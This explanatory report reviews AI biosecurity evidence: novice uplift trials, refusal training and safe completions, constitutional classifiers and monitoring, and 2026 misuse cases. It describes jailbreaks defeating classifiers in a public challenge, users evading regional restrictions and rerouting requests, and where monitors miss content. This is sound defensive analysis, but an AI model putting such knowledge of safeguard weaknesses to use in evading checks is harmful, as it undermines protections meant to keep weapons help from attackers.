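The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of about 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial was far less able to detect a difference between the groups.

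A standard approximation shows by how much. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of people each group needs is roughly:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the kind the researchers used, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Setting *p*₁ to 6.6% and *p*₂ to 20% gives 6.18 × 0.221 ÷ 0.018, or about 76 people per group, almost exactly the trial's group size. The trial could therefore reliably detect an increase in the success rate to about 20%, roughly three times the rate without AI, but not a much smaller increase.

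The researchers' own calculation supports this. They estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 20% of people complete without AI, this would mean that about 28% complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that AI helps at about 86%. The researchers did this analysis after the main result was known, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for settling the question.

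Even so, the result surprised forecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

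The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. That response is reasonable, because the trial made a huge effect from 2025 models less likely but could not rule out a smaller one.

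### Better results on a screen

Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio got a much more striking result with models of the same generation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Some problems were multiple-choice questions, and others involved writing programs or working through a long design exercise. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks, and those in the AI group could compare answers from several models.

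Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a large increase of roughly three and a half times. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is entirely above 1. On three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted, novices with AI outscored the experts, who worked without it.

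This result comes from a small number of people. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each. Alternating is a strength because it compares people with themselves, but ten people are a narrow sample of novices.

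AI gave no advantage on a long virology design exercise, where participants averaged 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's potential benefit. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by helping them find the right source.

About 90% of the participants with access to AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. The data do not fully support that conclusion, because participants were answering test questions about biology, and safeguards such as Anthropic's were not designed to block every such question.

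### Why the bench is different

Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer technology does not explain the difference. The two headline numbers also measure different things, and Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from written questions with those from laboratory work. Still, there are several reasons to expect AI to help more with written questions.

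A computer task ends with an answer, which a person can copy without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so the novices sometimes made the result worse. On a computer task, a novice could avoid this by leaving everything to the model. In an ordinary laboratory, a person still has to do the work, and one mistake can ruin several days of it.

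In the laboratory, novices also have to work out what to ask, and a beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter. The AI group in the Active Site trial could upload images, but 40% of them never did. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images, so poor use of AI is not a complete explanation.

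Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because some skills are easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the last, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports on a survey in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

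A reanalysis from November 2026 weakens the case that tacit knowledge explains the rest. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one core task that began with a choice people could make on a computer, before they touched any materials.

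The notebooks show that many AI users ordered the right materials for this task along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials had ordered the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. This made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. In their last attempt, however, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and four others chose the right materials but the wrong method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task.

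Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so some of the laboratory failures began with the models' errors. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about errors that novices miss, but it also weakens the case for treating practical skill as a fixed barrier, because developers can correct a model's errors. Still, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed, and those who chose an unworkable plan might have failed even with a good one. The 41% is therefore an upper estimate of how many would have succeeded with good advice.

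### What newer models might change

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a trial in which untrained people do laboratory work with a model released in 2026. The best evidence about untrained people in the laboratory is therefore more than a year old.

A new trial could find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better. These findings are about the quality of the advice, though, and only a trial can show whether better advice would improve novices' laboratory work.

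Anthropic has run planning trials with a 2026 model, but the participants were trained biologists. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers one trial on virology procedures and another on catastrophic scenarios. In the virology trial, participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The biologists' better plans are a reason to repeat the bench trials, but they do not show what a beginner could do with the same model.

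The forecasters do not expect a dramatic change. After seeing the Active Site results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These predictions should be treated with caution because the forecasters were wrong about the first trial, although that time they expected too much of AI. If a repeat trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

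Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but the original took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers released four leading models while the trial was running. The co-author considers skilled staff harder to find than money, and proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model are still a good guide.

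That schedule would work only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not help with a model that people have already downloaded. It would also fail if the danger could become intolerable between trials. The co-author therefore recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

Even repeating the study promptly would leave doubt about how well its results apply to real attackers. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and suitable materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask another person for help, whereas someone determined to cause harm might have months, accomplices and better tools built around the AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

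## What does refusal training do, and where does it fail?

Developers limit the help a model gives in biology without waiting for better uplift trials, and they begin with refusal training. This is a model-level safeguard because it is part of the model's own behaviour, whereas a classifier is a system-level safeguard that works from outside the model.

A model needs refusal training because its earlier training rewards plausible text on any subject, and so does little to make the model treat dangerous questions differently from harmless ones.

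### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts with written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by their authority. Rules at the top level, called root, come only from OpenAI, and neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override them. OpenAI also commits to never letting anyone use its models to create biological weapons. More detailed policies cover particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluating models.

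OpenAI then trains the model to apply the rules without seeing them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. In the first stage, the model learns from examples. The researchers take a request that raises a safety question, attach the relevant policy, and have a reasoning model consult the policy and write an answer. Another model checks these examples against the policy and discards those with unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the request and train the new model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the new model learns to recall the rules.

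In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to many requests, AI graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In older refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

For refusal training in biology, OpenAI uses real conversations, synthetic ones, and mixtures of the two based on threat scenarios, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Training makes the intended behaviour likely but not certain, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

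### What OpenAI's policy asks for

OpenAI wants its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable someone to make a biological weapon, and to answer ordinary biology questions in full. For dual-use requests, such as those about virology experiments or genetic engineering, the models should give only high-level explanations. OpenAI considers both step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work risky if misused. It deliberately errs on the side of caution in its default for the general public.

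Withholding troubleshooting help makes sense because such help could make up for some of the tacit knowledge a novice lacks. But a student whose harmless experiment has failed wants the same kind of help, and a model that follows the policy perfectly will refuse to give it.

The central test in the policy on wrongdoing that OpenAI adopted with GPT-5 is "meaningful facilitation". An answer fails this test if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act through instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. A user's stated purpose still matters, but only if they clearly express an intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

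### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models either answered a request in full or refused it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests, unrelated to biology, for the same technical information. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. In biology, this approach forces a developer either to refuse whole subjects, such as virology, or to risk giving dangerous detail to anyone whose request looks innocent.

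GPT-5's training focuses on the answer instead. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that briefly gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A safe completion helps as far as it safely can, for example by giving a general explanation without actionable detail.

Suppose a student asks how vaccines are made. A bare refusal would say only that the model cannot help with questions about viruses. A safe completion would explain that manufacturers produce a weakened or inactivated germ, or just a piece of one, then purify it and test the vaccine in people. It would leave out the laboratory methods and might suggest a textbook. A full answer would also compare the main types of vaccine, explain why many flu vaccines are made from virus grown in hens' eggs, and describe the checks on each batch.

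The model should give the full answer here. Refusing would be over-refusal (declining or blocking a harmless request), and the safe completion would withhold detail for no good reason. A safe completion would be appropriate if the student then asked for working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The model could still explain why vaccine makers grow pathogens and what precautions they take.

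To train this behaviour, Yuan and colleagues give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a minor or borderline violation scores something in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The following invented scores show how the rule might treat four answers to a dual-use request:

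| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If the researchers added them instead, the complete instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. A possible weakness, shown in the last row, is that a small violation can still raise the final score if it makes the answer more helpful. The rule therefore protects against minor leaks of detail only if the graders mark them down steeply.

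Other developers have taken a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within its policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes growing research on improving bare refusals. Its own method changes how a model responds to requests it would otherwise refuse, but not which requests those are.

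### How well safe completions worked

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered each request four times, and an AI grader judged the answers.

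In the controlled experiment, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests and by much less for the others. Safety gains were larger between the released models. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

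The large increase in helpfulness for malicious requests partly reflects how the researchers measured helpfulness. Their scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a higher score to an answer that adds safety information or a suitable alternative. A model trained to add these will therefore score higher even if it still withholds what the user asked for.

A separate test used 620 requests related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, the two kinds of training produced equally safe models, and safe completions were about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, but the models also differed in design, training data and general ability. There is therefore good evidence that safe completions are more helpful in biology, but GPT-5 Thinking's safety gain may have come from those other differences.

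When GPT-5 Thinking gave unsafe answers in the biology test, they tended to be less dangerous than o3's. The grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The difference matters because novices depend most on detailed instructions.

An AI grader that applies OpenAI's policy could repeat errors in that policy, so the researchers also asked people who had not seen it to compare answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, these reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the model with safe completions as safe, against 87% for the model with refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest ties. This supports the general result, but the researchers did not choose the reviewers for expertise in biology, which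 is needed to judge whether a technical answer would help an attacker.

### Refusal scores in 2026

OpenAI published biology results for three recent models in the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026. It used requests from synthetic data that it had kept out of training, from red-teaming and from real use. The scores count only the model's own responses, without the help of classifiers:

| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
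|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If these scores are simple proportions, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 57 in 1,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2 in 1,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Refusals of benign requests doubled, from 11 to 22 in 1,000. A "safe" response can be a refusal or a safe completion, so the safety scores are not refusal rates. They also do not measure how often the models give unsafe answers in everyday use, because the test includes requests from people who were trying to break the safeguards.

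OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved overall, both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. In biology, its scores show that it became safer but slightly more likely than its predecessor to refuse harmless questions.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to follow a stricter boundary, which the company can switch on in high-risk situations. The model then withholds detail on a wider range of dual-use requests, and it scored 0.977 for safe completion under these rules. This lets OpenAI be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk without imposing the same limits on everyone.

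Anthropic reported broadly similar results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, though for harmful requests in general rather than biology. The model reliably gave harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation, than when software developers used it without them. A score from one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

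### Where refusal training fails

A model cannot verify a user's identity or claims. When a company builds a product on an OpenAI model, the model's input may not even show whether there is a separate user, according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Safe completions reduce this problem by making the answer depend less on the person's apparent intentions, but a qualified virologist then gets the same general explanation as a stranger.

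Someone can also split a harmful aim into questions that each look innocent. The graders in Yuan and colleagues' method score one final answer at a time, and an answer that is harmless alone can still be useful in a larger plan. The model may detect a pattern within one conversation, but it normally can't access what the same person asked elsewhere.

In its threat model, OpenAI expects that a novice would probably need repeated help, tailored to their situation, at several stages of a weapons project, so it is less concerned about one bad answer getting through a single layer of defence. This is a reasonable argument against requiring every response to be perfect, but it also makes the pattern of requests more important than any one of them, and refusal training is poorly suited to finding such patterns.

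Training also generalises unevenly. Developers can train a model on only a limited number of examples, and the model has to handle requests that nobody anticipated. OpenAI says that earlier models had weak spots in both refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal, and that it gave GPT-6 Astra extra training on them. To check whether this training generalised, OpenAI tested the model on adversarial requests, half of which came from an automated attacker not used in training. GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. This is encouraging, but a model that resists one unfamiliar attacker may still fail against a person with a different approach.

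Jailbreaks are a more direct threat. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Attackers can also keep trying, so one of OpenAI's tests counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row if the attempts were independent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than this.

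A model's refusal behaviour can change between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 Thinking to refuse benign biology requests, but it was also slightly less safe on severe and dual-use ones. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused in one of SecureBio's tests when its classifiers were off, a problem OpenAI corrected before release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can also respond differently to the same requests on different days, even without an announced change of version. SecureBio now repeats its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, regularly, because a score in a system card describes a model only at launch.

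### Why developers keep it

Refusal training remains useful because it still works when a classifier does not. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past classifiers with jailbreaks and that developers may turn classifiers off for vetted users. Classifiers can also be left off by mistake, as they were for about eleven months in Anthropic's conversations with contractors. The model's own training may then be all that stops a dangerous answer from reaching the user.

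SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that testers can measure how much protection refusal training gives by itself if they switch off the classifiers and compare the model with a helpful-only version, which has neither classifiers nor learned refusals. Testing only the finished product could hide a weakness in the training, because a classifier might block every harmful request that the model would have answered.

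A classifier adds protection to refusal training only if it catches dangerous requests that the training misses. Suppose that the training misses 5% of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, 0.5% of dangerous requests will get past both. If every request that gets past the training also gets past the classifier, 5% will get past both, and the classifier adds nothing. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

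Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a downloaded copy keeps the tendency to refuse. But a person who has the weights can remove that tendency with further training.

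## What do classifiers and monitoring add?

Classifiers and monitoring give a developer more chances to stop a dangerous answer that refusal training lets through. A classifier checks a single exchange as it happens. Monitoring covers many past exchanges, so it can reveal a person who keeps returning to a dangerous project, and the developer can then act against the account.

### One request, step by step

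Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a virology experiment. Companies arrange their systems differently, but the request may go through as many as seven stages:

1. A classifier reads the request and can stop it before the model answers.
2. The model writes an answer, or refuses because of its training.
3. A classifier checks the answer.
4. If either check raises an alarm, the system blocks the answer or, as with biology questions to Claude Fable 5, passes the request to a different model.
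5. An automated system reviews the flagged exchange more thoroughly.
6. A human reviewer examines it if necessary.
7. The company may suspend the account and, in grave cases, report the person to the police.

The last three stages follow OpenAI's description of its own system in June 2025. Most harmless requests never get that far.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers named after the constitution, or set of written rules, on which Anthropic trains them. The rules set out which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For example, they allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many invented requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic then translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the same content appears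 in many forms.

Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The training data also includes a fixed set of harmless questions, which makes the classifiers less likely to block harmless content.

Invented examples are useful because real requests for help with a biological weapon are rare. If red-teamers find a new kind of attack, Anthropic can add examples of it and retrain the classifiers. But the examples cover only what Claude and the people who wrote the rules thought of, and an attacker will look for something else.

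Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rules for Claude Opus 4, the first model released with these classifiers. The rules sort uses into three categories: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but relevant to a weapons threat. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

### The first trials

The earliest results date from early 2025. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts by computer and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

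Anthropic had already offered outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 for reporting weaknesses in a prototype, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten prohibited questions in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic could not practically release it.

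An improved version did less well in a public challenge in February 2025, in which participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. At least the first question was passed by 339 people. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

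The winners needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). They also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. However, Anthropic cautioned that the released system might be easier to break, because it planned to use smaller classifiers and tolerate fewer false alarms.

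A successful jailbreak also tends to produce worse answers than a model without safeguards. The grader gave points for details that often appeared in the unprotected model's answers. The average scores for the eight questions add up to about 39 points for the jailbreaks and 56 for the unprotected model, though the jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one question. The jailbreak total probably understates what a patient attacker could get, because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question.

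### Finding and repairing weaknesses

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks to make 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked everything from an internal trial about planning an attack, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not aimed to block all of that test, which leaves out some clearly hazardous information. The 72.3% figure is more useful as a sign of how much the classifiers could hinder legitimate research, because virologists meet the same problems in their work.

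Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks after the release, so it turned the bug bounty into a continuing programme with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000. If a skilled red-teamer needs 50 hours to find an excellent universal jailbreak, the top reward is $520 an hour. The rewards give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of publishing or selling it. Anthropic also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks.

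Repairing a classifier can be quick. A language model writes many variations on a reported attack, and Anthropic uses them to train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes. Testing takes another hour or two, though deploying it can take days. In an experiment with about 16,000 requests from earlier red-teaming, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the first half of the attacks and tested it on the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a repair can make the system worse for scientists.

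Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of the system to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Such limited access would seriously hinder a novice who needs help throughout a project lasting weeks or months. Anthropic believes most of the risk comes from such projects, but acknowledges some uncertainty. If brief help were enough, occasional jailbreaks would matter much more.

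### The later version

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that needs less compute overall than the original classifiers and is harder to jailbreak. The original classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, but an answer that looks harmless alone can be dangerous in reply to a particular question. The new system evaluates the two together. In tests with human red-teamers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute use by 50%.

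Anthropic cut the extra computation by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes while processing text, so it adds almost no computation. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The system then combines the outputs of both. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

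| | First version, early 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 automated attempts succeeded | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 red-teaming attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | One in the public challenge | None found as of January 2026 |

The two versions were tested against attacks in different ways, so the results do not show exactly how much stronger the later one is. The refusal figure comes from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, also reports that it needs one-fortieth of the computation used by a single powerful classifier that checks every exchange, which is not the same baseline as the first version.

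Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that finding one had become difficult, though one may still exist. Anthropic reports that attacks vary widely in how much they degrade the model's answers. Some reduced its score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, but others did much less damage. Anthropic therefore thinks attackers could probably develop new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

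### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI also used two-stage monitoring for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to Teran, the system first identifies conversations about biology, then checks whether the answers are dangerous. Much like OpenAI's refusal policy, the monitor sorts content into red (weapons requests with no legitimate purpose, which the system blocks immediately), yellow (dual-use information) and green (basic science).

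An important measure of any such monitor is its recall, the share of dangerous content it catches. Misses accumulate when content has to trigger both stages. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of dangerous answers and the second catches 90% of those it receives. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The first stage should therefore err towards raising too many alarms, because the second can dismiss a false alarm but never receives an answer the first missed.

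Monitoring an account over time can make up for some of these misses. If a monitor catches only half of dangerous messages and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends ten such messages has a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one alarm (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999). OpenAI uses this advantage by looking for prolonged misuse as well as single bad requests. A universal jailbreak would largely remove the advantage, because an attack that gets one message past the monitor would probably work for the rest.

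### What the measures leave out

Anthropic's 2025 measures have a narrow aim. Anthropic says they do not aim to block single, commonly available facts, jailbreaks that work only for a few questions, or misuse unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

It makes sense for classifiers to let common facts through, because blocking them would inconvenience students without hindering an attacker who has a search engine. But because the classifiers target a narrow range of content, a low jailbreak rate doesn't measure every risk. Anthropic says it has less protection against approaches to weapons other than the ones it had in mind when training the classifiers.

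### Why most alarms are false

The rarity of attackers also determines how much work the later stages of review involve. Consider a hypothetical service with ten million biology conversations, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, or nine or ten conversations.
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 conversations.

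Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Reducing the false-alarm rate by 90% would still leave about 105 false alarms for every true one.

This is why companies put an automated review between the classifier and the human reviewers. Suppose the review dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. People then examine about 109 conversations, of which nine are malicious. At ten minutes each, this takes 18 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for all the original alarms. The review helps only if it can recognise the malicious cases, and a skilled attacker's conversation may look very much like a scientist's.

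The arithmetic is also a reason for a company to require stronger evidence for each more serious response. A mistaken block denies someone an answer, which they may be able to get elsewhere. A mistaken suspension could interrupt months of work, and a mistaken report to the police could do lasting harm. An alarm that is almost always false may justify a block, but it cannot justify a suspension or a police report without further investigation.

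### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, found through such investigations, in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own services. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

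The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have given a virus new or enhanced properties. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated anyway because of the combination of subject and institution. It found that the request was connected to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

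Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. The developer also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' models that were more likely to answer. The research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with it.

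In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu research. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical.

The classifiers did little to hinder the work in the other three cases, because it was dual-use and fell outside what they aim to block. One case was a grant application, all of which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour. The other two were state-supported computational projects with largely medical aims. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts behind both projects in May because the users had evaded its regional restrictions, so it did not need to decide whether the biology was malicious.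 Those grounds would not have applied to a similar researcher in a country it serves.

In most of the cases, Claude had already given some help by the time Anthropic banned the accounts. Headings in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, describe the activity as blocked, which overstates what the safeguards did.

### What the cases say about intent

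Experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw evidence that bad actors were secretly seeking AI's help. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious, saying that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon, but that the combination was concerning.

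Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, considers it a leap to treat the cases as proof of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military, he added, also pays for research on infectious diseases. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the researchers' publications, the institution's links and funding, and whether the country had such a programme. Hiding one's location could be a sign of secrecy, or of a scientist who wants the best available tool.

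The published evidence fits Koblentz's reading better. It shows that scientists evaded Anthropic's restrictions and that some of their work could be dangerous, but not what they or their governments planned to do with the results. The cases also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When the company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

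Even knowing what a scientist believes about a project would not always reveal whether it supports weapons development. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them about the weapons programme behind it.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. According to Gounder, no US law required the company to build the classifier or issue the report. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing calls for the government to review new models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultations.

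### Monitoring and privacy

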